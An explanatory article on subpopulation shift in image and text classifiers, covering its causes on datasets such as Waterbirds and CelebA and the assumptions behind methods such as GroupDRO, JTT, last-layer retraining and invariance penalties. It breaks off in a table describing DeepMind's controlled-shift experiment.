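# Causes of subpopulation shift and which training methods work against each

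## What subpopulation shift is and what causes it

Subpopulation shift is a machine learning problem in which a model is used on a different mix of groups than it was trained on and does badly on some of them. For example, a chest X-ray classifier may be trained mostly on one hospital's patients and then used on another's. The usual test score is an average over all examples, so the model's failure can go unnoticed as long as the groups it does badly on are rare.

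Much of the research uses a small artificial dataset called Waterbirds. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues made it in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019) by cutting birds out of photographs from an existing collection and pasting each one onto a new background of water (ocean or lake) or land (bamboo or broadleaf forest). The task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. Gulls, pelicans, puffins, grebes, mallards and some others count as waterbirds, and the rest count as landbirds. In the training set, 95% of waterbirds appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land.

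The label is the kind of bird. The background is an attribute, which is a property of the input other than the label. A group, or subpopulation, is the set of examples that share a label and an attribute value, so Waterbirds has four groups. *ExMap* (2024), a paper on finding groups without annotations, lists the number of images in each group. Slides by Sagawa, Koh and colleagues (2020) for *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* give an ordinary network's error rate on each group, which the last column converts to accuracy.

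| Group | Training images | Test images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 (73.0%) | 2,255 (38.9%) | 99.6% |
| Landbird on water | 184 (3.8%) | 2,255 (38.9%) | 79% |
| Waterbird on land | 56 (1.2%) | 642 (11.1%) | 60% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 (22.0%) | 642 (11.1%) | 95% |

The order matters when comparing papers, because *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) gives the same four training counts but assigns them to the groups in reverse. A rule that classified each bird by the background alone would be right on 95% of the training images and exactly half of the test images.

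"Ordinary" training here means empirical risk minimisation, or ERM, which minimises the average loss over the training set. The loss is a number that measures how wrong a prediction is. If n_g of the n training examples belong to group g, and L_g is the average loss on them, ERM minimises

Σ_g (n_g / n) · L_g

Each group therefore counts in proportion to its size, and the 56 waterbirds on land get 1.2% of the weight. Sagawa and colleagues used ERM to train a ResNet-50, a standard image network. Its average test accuracy was 97.3%, but its accuracy on waterbirds on land was 60.0%. The lower figure is the worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the group where the model does worst.

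Low weight is only part of the explanation, though. The same network classified every training image correctly, including the 56 rare ones, but failed to generalise from them, presumably because a large network can memorise a few exceptions and keep using the background for everything else. When Sagawa and colleagues made a perfect fit impossible by strongly penalising large network weights, ERM's accuracy on the rare group was low even in training (35.7%, compared with 21.3% in the test). The *ExMap* experiments provide direct evidence that ERM relies on the background, since removing the backgrounds lowered an ERM network's test accuracy by 53.9 points.

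These figures depend on the training set-up. *ExMap* reports 76.8% worst-group accuracy for its own ERM baseline, which is higher than the 60.0% reported in 2019 but still more than 20 points below the baseline's average of 98.1%. The gap also appears on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs in which the label is hair colour and the attribute is gender. Sagawa and colleagues measured 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% on the worst group. Blond men make up 1,387 of CelebA's 162,770 training images.

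Newer models also have this problem. In *Parameter-Efficient Distributionally Robust Adaptation of Tabular Foundation Models under Subpopulation Shift*, Kim, Jo and Chae (2026) tested TabPFN-3, a pretrained model for tables that takes labelled rows as context, on simulated data with two common and two rare groups. When the common groups supplied 90% of the training data, accuracy averaged across the groups was about 66%, and worst-group accuracy was about 31%.

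### Three factors that can change

Rarity in training is one reason for a failure on a group, and there are others. Take an example with input x, true label y, attribute a, and a recorded label, which is whatever the annotator wrote down. The chain rule of probability splits their joint distribution into three factors:

P(y, a) · P(x | y, a) · P(recorded label | x, y, a)

This factorization holds without any assumptions, so if the deployment data differ from the training data in any of these quantities, at least one of the factors must differ.

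P(y, a) is how common each group is. A change in it, with each group's contents unchanged, is a proportion shift. P(x | y, a) is the distribution of inputs within a group, and a change in it is a within-group shift. The last factor describes how the data is labeled. It includes label noise, where recorded labels differ from the true ones, either at random or more often in some groups.

Waterbirds can illustrate all three. Its training and test sets were built with different group proportions, which is a proportion shift. *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift* (2025) found distinct clusters among the waterbirds, one of upright gulls and another of compact diving birds such as grebes and auklets. If the waterbirds on land were mostly gulls in training and mostly grebes in use, that would be a within-group shift, because the group's images would be quite different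 even if its share stayed at 1.2%.

The dataset may already contain some label noise. A species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) classes the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee as waterbirds, but all three are landbirds under the rule used by Sagawa and colleagues. The error may be confined to that list.

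The boundary between the first two factors depends on how finely the groups are defined. Suppose a model correctly classifies 90% of gulls on land and 50% of grebes on land. With equal numbers of each, its accuracy on "waterbirds on land" is 70%. If grebes become 90% of the group, accuracy falls to 54%. Someone who records only the background sees this as a within-group shift, while someone who also records the species sees a shift in the proportions of two smaller groups.

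Label noise is unusual in that it can lower a model's measured accuracy without changing the model. If a two-class model is right 95% of the time and a random 10% of the test labels are flipped, its measured accuracy becomes 0.9 × 95% + 0.1 × 5% = 86%, because it loses credit for many correct answers and gains credit for only a few mistakes. In training data, the same noise can change what the model learns.

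### Four kinds of proportion shift

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Change is Hard*, derive four basic shifts by splitting a prediction into an attribute term and a class term. All four are changes to P(y, a), which the tables show using four different training sets of 100 images. Suppose that the four groups are equally common when the model is used, with 25 images each in every 100.

A spurious correlation is an association between attribute and label that holds in training but not in use:

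| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 45 | 5 |
| Landbird | 5 | 45 |

Both kinds of bird are equally common here, and so are both backgrounds. But each kind of bird appears more often with one of the backgrounds, so the background looks like a good clue to the kind of bird.

In attribute imbalance, some attribute values are rare in training but not in use:

| | Water background | Land background |
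|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 45 | 5 |
| Landbird | 45 | 5 |

Now the background carries no information about the bird. The model has simply had little practice with land.

Class imbalance is the same thing for labels, some of which are rare in training but not in use:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 5 | 5 |
| Landbird | 45 | 45 |

A model trained on this will lean towards "landbird" whenever the picture is unclear, whatever the background.

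Finally, some attribute values may be absent from training and present in use. Yang and colleagues call this attribute generalization:

| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 50 | 0 |
| Landbird | 50 | 0 |

Unseen attribute values fit awkwardly under subpopulation shift. Formally, only the group proportions change, from zero in training to above zero at test time. But if the training data contain no birds on land, for example, they provide no way to estimate P(x | y, a) for those groups, and the model has to rely on what it learned from birds over water.

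Real datasets mix these types. Yang and colleagues classify Waterbirds as a case of spurious correlation, attribute imbalance and class imbalance. Bird type and background are correlated in the training set but not in the test set, and land backgrounds fall from 74% of the training images to half of the test images. The class mix barely changes, since landbirds make up 77% of the training set and 78% of the test set. *Transfer Learning under Group-Label Shift* (2025) describes the test set as balanced across all combinations of bird and background, but the backgrounds are balanced only within each kind of bird. The scarcity of waterbirds matters when someone scores the groups separately or uses the model where waterbirds are common.

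### How the mix alone lowers accuracy

Write A_g for a model's accuracy on group g and q_g for that group's share of the data in use. The average accuracy is then

Σ_g q_g · A_g

A pure proportion shift changes only the groups' shares of the data. The contents and labels within each group stay the same, so a fixed model's accuracy on each group, A_g, does too. Suppose a model has accuracies of 95% and 60% on two groups. If the groups make up 90% and 10% of the data, its average accuracy is 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5%. At 50/50, the average is 0.5 × 95 + 0.5 × 60 = 77.5%, even though the model is no worse on either group. The 14-point drop equals the share that moved from the first group to the second (0.4) times the accuracy gap between them (35 points). If the groups had equal accuracy, changing the mix would not affect the average. A shift to 100/0 would raise the average to 95% without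 any improvement in the model.

The headline Waterbirds accuracy of 97.3% works the same way. Sagawa and colleagues computed it by weighting each group's test accuracy by that group's share of the training set. Weighting the accuracies in the first table by each group's share of the test set instead gives an average of 86.7% for the same network. Both averages are correct, but they describe populations with different proportions of each group.

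Usually nobody knows the future mix. One response is to prepare for the least favourable one, and this turns out to be simpler than it sounds. Let L_g now be the expected loss on group g. Whatever the shares are, they are non-negative and sum to one, so the average loss Σ_g q_g · L_g cannot exceed the largest L_g. A population that consists entirely of the worst group reaches that limit. Hence

max over all mixes of Σ_g q_g · L_g = max over groups of L_g

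Sagawa and colleagues get the result from linear programming. The average loss is a linear function of the group proportions, so it reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible mixes, where the mix contains only one group. Minimizing the worst group's loss therefore protects against every mix, without having to predict which one will occur. By the same argument, worst-group accuracy is a lower bound on average accuracy for any mix.

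Worst-group accuracy is a cautious target, because no real collection of bird photographs will consist only of waterbirds in forests. Sagawa and colleagues chose mixes of known groups because wider sets of distributions can include implausible ones and produce overly pessimistic models. Worst-group accuracy is also a lower bound only for mixes of those groups, and only if the contents of each group stay the same. If the waterbirds on land change from gulls to grebes, accuracy can fall below it.

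### Narrow and wide uses of the term

In most of the papers cited so far, subpopulation shift means only the first factor. *Mind the GAP* (Rudner, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes the training and test data as mixtures of the same group distributions with different weights. Kim and colleagues still use that definition in October 2026, and their simulation keeps the distribution within each group fixed. Yang and colleagues note that real data can also have wrong labels and wrong attributes, which their benchmark leaves out.

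The broad sense of "subpopulation shift" covers a change in any of the three factors. It suits someone who has deployed a model and sees its accuracy fall for one group of patients, because the fall looks much the same whether those patients became more numerous, came from a new scanner or received careless diagnoses. It also causes some confusion over terms. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025) sorts the causes into selection bias, spurious correlation and label shift, where "label shift" means a change in how common the labels are, not errors in the labels. Medical imaging researchers have another classification, based on causal structure.

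The distinction matters in practice because a remedy usually acts on one factor. The textbook remedy for a known proportion shift is to multiply each example's loss by its group's share in use divided by that group's share in training. Liu and colleagues note that these weights make the weighted training loss an unbiased estimate of the loss in use. Matching the Waterbirds test mix would take a weight of about 9.5 for a waterbird on land and about 0.5 for a landbird on land. The same weights do very little against a within-group shift, since giving 56 pictures of gulls a weight of 9.5 adds no pictures of other waterbirds. For an unseen attribute value, the weight is undefined because the share in training is zero.

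Weighting can do harm when labels are wrong. Suppose annotators record 1% of the 3,498 landbirds on land as waterbirds. Those 35 images join the smallest group, waterbirds on land, where they make up 38% of the 91 images and also receive the weights meant for rare waterbirds. Errors in the attribute cause similar trouble. *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise* (Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues, 2024) shows in theory and in experiments that upweighting small groups and downsampling large ones are both vulnerable to noise in the group annotations.

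## How the training methods work and what each assumes

The weights at the end of the last section came from a known future mix of groups. Much of the work on subpopulation shift is about choosing weights with less information, sometimes without a record of the groups. Other methods change the features or the images instead of the weights.

### Reweighting and resampling

Without a forecast of the mix, the simplest choice is to let every group count equally. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues (2020), in *An investigation of why overparameterization exacerbates spurious correlations*, multiply each example's loss by 1/p_g, where p_g is its group's share of the training set. With n examples and K groups, a weight of

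n / (K · n_g)

does the same job and keeps the average weight at one. The formula also works for classes, if n_g counts the examples with a given label and K is the number of labels. For Waterbirds, the two versions give:

| Group | Images | Group weight | Share of total | Class weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Landbird on land | 3,498 | 0.34 | 25% | 0.65 | 47.5% |
| Landbird on water | 184 | 6.5 | 25% | 0.65 | 2.5% |
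| Waterbird on land | 56 | 21.4 | 25% | 2.15 | 2.5% |
| Waterbird on water | 1,057 | 1.13 | 25% | 2.15 | 47.5% |

Group weights make one waterbird on land count as much as 62 landbirds on land. Class weights need only the class labels, which every training set has. They suit class imbalance but not a spurious correlation, because they leave bird type and background correlated. A rule that used only the background would still be right on 95% of the weighted data.

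Resampling gets the same effect by drawing rare examples more often. If every group is equally likely at each draw, a pass of 4,795 draws shows each image of a waterbird on land about 21 times. Subsampling instead discards images from the larger groups until every group is the size of the smallest. On Waterbirds that leaves 56 images per group, or 224 in total, which is less than 5% of the data. Even so, subsampling can work in large networks where weights fail.

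All of this assumes that only the proportions of the groups change between training and test data. Group weights give the 56 photographs of waterbirds on land a quarter of the training signal, so anything peculiar to those photographs can strongly influence the model.

### GroupDRO

Equal weights are a guess, since a small group can be easy and a large one hard. Group distributionally robust optimisation, or GroupDRO, sets the weights from the losses instead. It looks for the model with the smallest worst-group loss:

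min over models of max over groups of L_g

Sagawa and colleagues found that training could become unstable when each step went entirely to the group with the highest loss, so their version keeps a weight w_g for every group and shifts the weights gradually. Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, write the update as

w_g ← w_g · exp(η · L_g)

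followed by a rescaling so that the weights sum to one. The network then takes an ordinary gradient step on Σ_g w_g · L_g, and the cycle repeats. The step size η is small (0.01 by default in the benchmark by Yang and colleagues).

Suppose four groups start with equal weights, and their losses stay at 0.1, 0.2, 0.8 and 1.5 for 100 steps with η = 0.01. The group with the loss of 1.5 ends with half the total weight, and the group with the loss of 0.1 has 12%. In real training, the extra weight lowers the worst group's loss, and its share of the weight stops growing once the losses are equal. The procedure adds less than 5% to the running time.

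For convex losses, Sagawa and colleagues prove that the right fixed weights can replace the updates. The proof doesn't cover neural networks, whose losses are not convex, and the same paper gives a nonconvex counterexample with two data points. The best achievable worst-case loss in that example is 0.6, but every choice of fixed weights leads to a model with a loss of 1.0 on one of the points.

Weights based on group size can also lower worst-group accuracy in practice. MultiNLI is a dataset of sentence pairs, and the model must decide whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. The attribute is whether the second sentence contains a negation word such as "never". Weighting the six groups equally gave a worst-group accuracy of 64.8%, slightly below ERM's 66.4%, apparently because training overemphasised the rarest group.

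GroupDRO relies on the training loss, but small groups tend to do much worse on new data than in training. On Waterbirds, the accuracy of a regularised GroupDRO model fell by 15.4 points between training and test for the smallest group and by 1.0 point for the largest. Sagawa and colleagues therefore add C/√n_g to each group's loss before taking the maximum, where n_g is the group's size and C is a constant that they tune. With C = 2, the best value on Waterbirds, the addition is 0.27 for waterbirds on land and 0.03 for landbirds on land, and worst-group accuracy rose from 84.6% to 90.5%. With C = 4, the correction was too large and the model did worse on the common groups.

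GroupDRO needs a group annotation for every training example and, like worst-group accuracy itself, takes each group's contents as fixed. (Hierarchical DRO, a later extension, relaxes that condition.)

### Why the weights can stop mattering

Reweighting and GroupDRO both act through the training loss, and a large network can bring that loss close to zero on every example. When every group's loss L_g is zero, any weighted average of these losses is also zero, and so is the largest. A network that reaches this point is optimal for ERM, reweighting and GroupDRO. Many networks fit the training data perfectly, and behavior on new images depends on which of them training reaches.

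Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained a convolutional network to tell cats from dogs for 1,000 epochs, or passes through the data. Their class weights ranged from 256:1 in favour of one animal to 256:1 in favour of the other. Early in training, the weights strongly affected how many test images the network classified as dogs, but by the end there was no clear relationship between the two.

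On average, 82% of the differently weighted models also gave the same answer for a test image, compared with 78% of models with the same weighting but different random starting points. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the first uses a majority vote over nine runs per weighting, which raises agreement, but the weighting clearly mattered little. *Understand the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning on Dataset Shift* (2025) repeated the experiments on a small scale and found consistent results.

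The reason is easiest to see in a linear classifier with the usual logistic loss. When it classifies an example correctly by a large margin m, the loss is about e^(−m). A weight of 62 raises this to 62 · e^(−m), or about e^(−(m − 4.1)), which is the loss of an unweighted example whose margin is smaller by 4.1.

If the classifier can get every training example right, training can always lower the loss further by scaling up the coefficients. The margins then grow without limit, and a fixed handicap of 4.1 becomes negligible. The classifier's direction converges to the one that maximises the smallest margin, which depends on where the training points lie and not on their weights. *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* (Xu, Ye and Ruan, 2021) gives a formal account of the same effect in deep networks.

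Even if the example weights change during training, they may have no effect on the final model. Zhai and colleagues showed this for a linear model with squared loss and more coefficients than examples. Each gradient step changes the coefficients by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If those inputs are linearly independent, only one set of coefficients that such steps can reach fits all the data, so every weighting that achieves zero training loss produces the same model. They confirmed this with ERM, reweighting and GroupDRO on six images of handwritten digits, and extended the proof to very wide networks.

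Real networks are narrower than those the theorem covers, and their training stops before the limit it describes. When Sagawa and colleagues trained a network with GroupDRO until it fitted every Waterbirds training image, it still beat ERM by 16.9 points on the worst group. On CelebA, the two methods scored the same. Training for language models may also stop long before the weights lose their effect. BERT, a pretrained language model, is typically fine-tuned for three or four epochs, while in Byrd and Lipton's experiments the effect of the more extreme weights took over 100 epochs to settle.

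Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues attribute the shared solution's poor performance on rare groups to a preference in training for fits that memorise as few examples as possible. A Waterbirds network that relies on the background has to memorise the 240 images where bird and background disagree. If a network that relied on the bird's appearance were unsure or wrong about 10% of images, it would have to memorise about 480, so training would favour the background. Weights do not change this, because the number of images to memorise stays the same.

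"An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations" proves that, in a simplified linear model with an extremely large majority group, the worst-group error is at least 2/3 once the model is large enough to memorise the training data. A small model in the same setting can get below 1/4. The paper's experiments on real images show a similar pattern. When networks were trained on CelebA with group weights, the narrowest had a worst-group error of 25.6%, while those wide enough to fit all the training data had errors above 60%.

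#### Restoring the effect

Subsampling changes how many images a network must memorise. Of the 224 Waterbirds images that remain, half have mismatched backgrounds, so a network that relies on the background must memorise 112 images, compared with about 22 for one that relies on the bird. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues found that larger networks did better on the worst group when trained on subsampled data. On CelebA, worst-group error fell to 15.1% using 3.4% of the images.

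The other remedy is to prevent a perfect fit. An ℓ2 penalty, which adds the squared size of the network's coefficients to the loss, keeps the margins from growing and so keeps the handicap relevant. Early stopping ends training while the weights still have an effect. Sagawa and colleagues tried both, and measured worst-group test accuracy:

| | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, GroupDRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, GroupDRO |
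|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual penalty, full training | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% |
| Strong ℓ2 penalty | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% |
| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% |

Regularisation alone makes ERM worse, because a model that cannot fit everything fits worst on the groups that contribute least to the average loss. A theoretical result in *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) is consistent with this. It shows a trade-off between avoiding the spurious feature and predicting well on data like the training data, so some reliance on that feature can lower the ordinary test loss.

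The penalty also has to be much stronger than usual. For Waterbirds it was 10,000 times the default, and Zhai and colleagues show that a penalty too weak to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data gives a result close to ERM. On MultiNLI a stronger penalty did not help, but early stopping did. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, does not penalise large coefficients, and Byrd and Lipton found that it did not restore the effect of the weights.

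They also raise a methodological objection that seems right to me. The weight is supposed to express how common a group will be, but its effect depends on an unrelated setting, the strength of the penalty. In practice, people tune that setting on validation data, which requires group annotations.

### Choosing weights without group annotations

Annotating every training example is expensive, and impossible for an attribute nobody has thought of. Several methods instead use a model's losses or errors to find the examples that need more weight.

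CVaR-DRO (CVaR stands for conditional value at risk) minimises the average loss over the worst-off fraction α of the training examples. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues (2021), in *Just Train Twice*, write the objective as

max over q of Σ_i q_i · ℓ_i, with each q_i ≤ 1/(αn)

where ℓ_i is the loss on example i, and the q_i are non-negative weights that sum to one. The cap stops the weight from piling up on a single example, so the maximum spreads it evenly over the αn examples with the highest losses. No group that makes up a share α or more of the data can have a higher average loss than that set. The method therefore covers every such group without anyone having to say what the groups are.

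However, the worst-off set can fill up with hard examples from common groups. On Waterbirds, the best α was 0.2, which gives a set of 959 images, 17 times the size of the rarest group. The set also changes as the model learns, and at some points in training it included only about 20% of the waterbirds on land.

Just Train Twice, or JTT, fixes the set in advance:

1. Train a network by ERM for T steps, stopping before it can memorise the exceptions.
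2. Collect the training examples that it gets wrong. This is the error set.
3. Train a second network by ERM on data that repeat each example in the error set λ times.

The method assumes that an early ERM network makes its mistakes mainly on the groups that need help. This was largely true on Waterbirds. The error set contained 49 of the 56 waterbirds on land (87.5%). These made up 19.1% of the error set, which implies that it held about 257 images. With λ = 10, the share of waterbirds on land in the training data would rise from 1.2% to about 7%.

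More than half of the error set, however, consisted of waterbirds on water, which are not a rare group and do follow the background rule. Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues suggest that this is due to class imbalance, since waterbirds are the rarer label. Removing those images from the error set lowered worst-group accuracy from 86.7% to 80.7%. Replacing each image in the set with a random one from the same group lowered accuracy by less than a point. JTT thus seems to work as a rough form of group reweighting, in which the particular images matter little.

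JTT is sensitive to when the error set is computed. On Waterbirds it worked well with a first stage of 40 to 60 epochs and less well outside that range. Recomputing the error set every 10 epochs during the second stage gave 77.1% accuracy on the worst group, compared with 88.6% when it was recomputed every 50 epochs. JTT also needs some group annotations to choose T and λ. Tuning for average accuracy gave a worst-group accuracy of 62.5%, compared with 86.7% when tuning for the worst group, although about 119 annotated validation images were enough for this tuning.

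Learning from Failure, or LfF, trains two networks side by side and makes one of them deliberately biased. If p is the probability that the biased network gives to the true label, its loss is

(1 − p^q) / q

The gradient of this loss is the ordinary one multiplied by p^q, so examples that the network already finds easy count more. With q = 0.7, an example at p = 0.9 gets 4.7 times the multiplier of one at p = 0.1. The biased network should therefore settle on whatever pattern is easiest to learn, such as the background. The other network weights each example by

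loss of biased network / (loss of biased network + loss of other network)

using the ordinary loss for both. Suppose the biased network gives a waterbird on land a probability of 0.1 and the other network gives it 0.6. Its weight is then 0.82. A typical landbird on land, at 0.95 and 0.8, gets 0.19.

LfF and JTT both assume that the misleading pattern is easier to learn than the right one. Both also treat a wrongly labelled example as a model error and give it extra weight.

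### Retraining only the last layer

Most layers of a deep classifier turn the image into a list of numbers, called features, and a final linear layer turns the features into a prediction. A network that relies on the background may still have features that describe the bird. If it does, only the last layer needs to change.

Deep feature reweighting (DFR), introduced in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, trains a network by ERM, freezes the features, and refits the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers of examples from each group. Classifier retraining (CRT), an earlier method for class imbalance, refits the last layer on class-balanced samples. CRT needs no group annotations, but like class weights, it does not remove correlations within classes.

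Because of the overfitting described above, the network already has almost no loss on its training images, so refitting on a rebalanced set of those images would correct little. Nguyen, Zhang and Nguyen (2022), in *Improved Group Robustness via Classifier Retraining on Independent Splits*, divide the data, train the features on one part, and run GroupDRO on the last layer with the other. In plots of the Waterbirds features, the rare groups were more clearly separated from the common ones on unseen images than on training images. A single linear layer can also memorise much less than the full network, so GroupDRO needs less regularisation there.

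Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues (2024), in *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation*, refine last-layer retraining so that it needs no group annotations. They run the ERM network on held-out data, select the k examples with the highest loss and the k with the lowest in each class, and refit the last layer on them. The selection is roughly balanced across groups because high-loss examples come disproportionately from rare groups and low-loss ones from common groups. To choose k, they automatically split the validation data into subsets with different group mixes and pick the value that gives the highest accuracy on the worst subset.

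If a dataset has two misleading attributes and the annotations cover only one, balancing the annotated groups can leave the model dependent on the other. Selecting examples by their loss might address both, because it doesn't rely on these annotations.

All versions of last-layer retraining assume that the network's features already contain the information the classifier needs. If the network never learned features that distinguish a grebe from a landbird, no choice of final layer will separate them.

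### Penalising dependence on the attribute

Invariance methods add a penalty to the loss that discourages features from depending on the attribute. They need the attribute of every training example.

CORAL, short for correlation alignment, compares the features' averages and spreads. For attribute values a and b, with feature means μ and covariance matrices C, the penalty has the form

‖μ_a − μ_b‖² + ‖C_a − C_b‖²

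DANN, a domain-adversarial neural network, trains an extra classifier to predict the attribute from the features. It also trains the feature layers to make this classifier fail, by reversing the sign of the classifier's gradient before it reaches those layers.

CORAL and DANN both push towards features that have the same distribution for every attribute value, which causes a problem when the label depends on the attribute. If the features matched perfectly on Waterbirds, any classifier using them would predict "waterbird" equally often on both backgrounds. But waterbirds make up 85% of the training images on water and 1.6% of those on land, so such a classifier would get at least 21.6% of the training images wrong. The methods make more sense when each label is equally common across attribute values and only the look of the images differs, as with two hospital scanners that serve similar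 patients.

Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, asks for something weaker. The features may differ between attribute values, but the same final classifier must be the best one for each. A practical version minimises

Σ_a [ L_a + λ · ‖∇_w L_a‖² ]

where L_a is the average loss for attribute value a, and the gradient is taken with respect to a fixed final classifier w. A gradient of zero for every a means that no attribute value would benefit from a small change to w.

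That condition holds for Waterbirds if the bird's appearance determines the label. When a picture is unclear, though, the best guess depends on how common waterbirds are against that background, so the best classifier differs between backgrounds. Overfitting can also undermine IRM. If the network fits every training example, the losses and their gradients go to zero, and so does the penalty.

### Mixing and generating examples

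Mixup trains on blends of two random examples. With a random number λ between 0 and 1, it uses

λ · x_i + (1 − λ) · x_j as the input and λ · y_i + (1 − λ) · y_j as the label

Mixup trains on blends of two examples and their labels, which discourages abrupt changes in the prediction between training examples. It needs no annotations beyond the labels and does not target any particular shift. In about 90% of random Waterbirds pairs, both birds match their backgrounds, so the background still predicts the label after blending. For example, a blend of 70% landbird on land and 30% waterbird on water has a label that is 70% landbird and a background that is 70% land.

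LISA uses the attribute annotations to choose the pairs. Some pairs have the same label but different attributes, such as a landbird on land and a landbird on water, while others have the same attribute but different labels. Both kinds make the background less useful for predicting the label. LISA can form 59,192 pairs of waterbirds from opposite backgrounds, but every pair includes one of the same 56 waterbirds on land.

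Learned augmentation creates the missing examples instead. CycleGAN is an image generator that learns to translate between two collections of pictures without matched pairs. One network, G, turns land scenes into water scenes, and another, F, does the reverse. Two further networks try to tell the translations from real pictures, which pushes G and F towards realistic results. A cycle penalty,

‖F(G(x)) − x‖

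keeps the translation close to reversible. Afterwards, G can turn a landbird on land into a landbird on water, which joins the training set with its old label.

This method assumes that the translation changes the attribute and nothing relevant to the label. In the Waterbirds dataset, 85% of the water pictures contain waterbirds, so making a land picture resemble the water pictures might change the bird as well as the background. Training a separate translator for each class avoids this, but the waterbird translator then has only 56 land pictures to learn from. The method suits attributes with plenty of examples. It can also help with a new scanner if images from that scanner are available, even without diagnoses.

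### What each method assumes

Each method should fail when its assumption doesn't hold. JTT, LfF and CVaR-DRO train without group annotations, but choosing good settings for them usually requires a small annotated validation set.

| Method | Annotations for training | Assumed cause | Predicted point of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class reweighting or resampling | Labels | Class imbalance | Spurious correlation within the classes |
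| Group reweighting or resampling | Labels and groups | Proportion shift | Network fits every example; rare group changes in appearance |
| Group subsampling | Labels and groups | Proportion shift | Smallest group has too few examples |
| GroupDRO | Labels and groups | Any new mix of the known groups | Network fits every example; unknown groups; within-group shift |
| CVaR-DRO | Labels | Any new mix of sufficiently large groups | Hard or mislabelled examples from common groups |
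| JTT | Labels | Rare groups that an early ERM model gets wrong | Errors that come from label noise; badly timed first stage |
| LfF | Labels | Spurious correlation that is easy to learn | Label noise; misleading pattern harder to learn than the right one |
| DFR | Labels, plus groups on held-out data | Proportion shift, with adequate features | Features lack the needed information |
| CRT | Labels | Class imbalance, with adequate features | Spurious correlation within the classes |
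| IRM | Labels and attributes | Spurious correlation, with one best classifier for all attribute values | Unclear inputs whose best guess depends on the attribute; network fits every example |
| CORAL, DANN | Labels and attributes | Inputs look different across attribute values | Label frequencies differ between attribute values |
| Mixup | Labels | None in particular | Spurious correlation, which the blends preserve |
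| LISA | Labels and attributes | Spurious correlation | Very few distinct examples in the rare group; unseen attribute values |
| CycleGAN augmentation | Labels and attributes | Rare attribute values, or a change in appearance that a translator can learn | Translation alters the label; no images of the new attribute value |

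## An experiment on images with controlled attributes

Waterbirds is a poor dataset for testing these predictions because it combines a spurious correlation with attribute and class imbalance, and a method's gain could come from correcting any of them. In *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift*, Wiles, Gowal and colleagues at DeepMind (2021) isolated each kind of shift by controlling the mix of training data. They built training sets from six image datasets, with one kind of shift at a time, and compared 19 methods, training more than 85,000 models in total.

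### The model behind the design

The experiment rests on a simple account of where images come from. Each image has hidden factors z, such as the shape, colour, size, position and angle of an object. Some of these appear in the data as recorded attributes y¹ to y^K, and one of the attributes is the label. An image arises in three steps:

1. Draw the hidden factors z from p(z).
2. Draw each attribute yⁱ from p(yⁱ | z).
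3. Draw the image x from p(x | z).

Summing over the hidden factors gives

p(y¹, …, y^K, x) = p(y¹, …, y^K) · p(x | y¹, …, y^K)

Wiles and colleagues assume that training and test data differ only in the first factor, how often each combination of attributes occurs, and that the process that produces images from a combination stays the same. With one label y and one other attribute a, the factors are P(y, a) and P(x | y, a), so the design covers proportion shifts and excludes within-group shifts.

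The formula also suggests three remedies. Resampling corrects the first factor directly. An image generator estimates the second factor and produces the missing images. Representation learning tries to recover z from the image, because a classifier that can detect the shape doesn't have to infer it from the colour.

### Building the shifts from coloured shapes

dSprites is a dataset of hearts, ellipses and squares in varying positions, sizes and angles. Wiles and colleagues coloured the shapes red, green or blue and made shape the label. In the test distribution, each of the nine combinations has a share of one ninth. The code that Google DeepMind released lets a user build other mixes by assigning a sampling probability to each part of the distribution.

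To create a spurious correlation, the experiment pairs each shape with its own colour. The training set contains all the matched images, plus N images drawn from the uniform mix. N must be at least 1, because if every heart were red and nothing else were, "heart" and "red" would describe the same images, and nobody could tell which one the network was supposed to learn.

For attribute imbalance, which the paper calls low-data drift, the training set contains all the red and green shapes but only N blue ones. Setting N to zero makes blue an unseen attribute value. At least two colours must remain in training so that the network has a chance to learn that colour doesn't matter.

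Wiles and colleagues justify the choice of shifts by writing the frequency of a label as

p(y) = Σ_a p(y | a) · p(a)

Attribute imbalance and unseen attribute values change p(a), while a spurious correlation changes p(y | a). Class imbalance would also change p(y | a), in the same way for every colour. The experiment does not test class imbalance separately.

Two further conditions start from attribute imbalance. In one, N stays at 10 while the share of wrong labels rises. In the other, blue shapes stay at 0.1% of the training set while the set shrinks, so there are ten blue shapes in 10,000 images but only one in 1,000.

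The other five datasets follow the same pattern:

| Dataset | Images | Label | Attribute | Rare or unseen values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Drawn shapes | Shape | Colour | 1 of 3 colours |
| MPI3D | Photographs of objects on a robotic arm | Shape | Object colour | 4 of 6 colours |
| Shapes3D | Rendered shapes in a room | Shape | Object colour | 8 of 10 colours |
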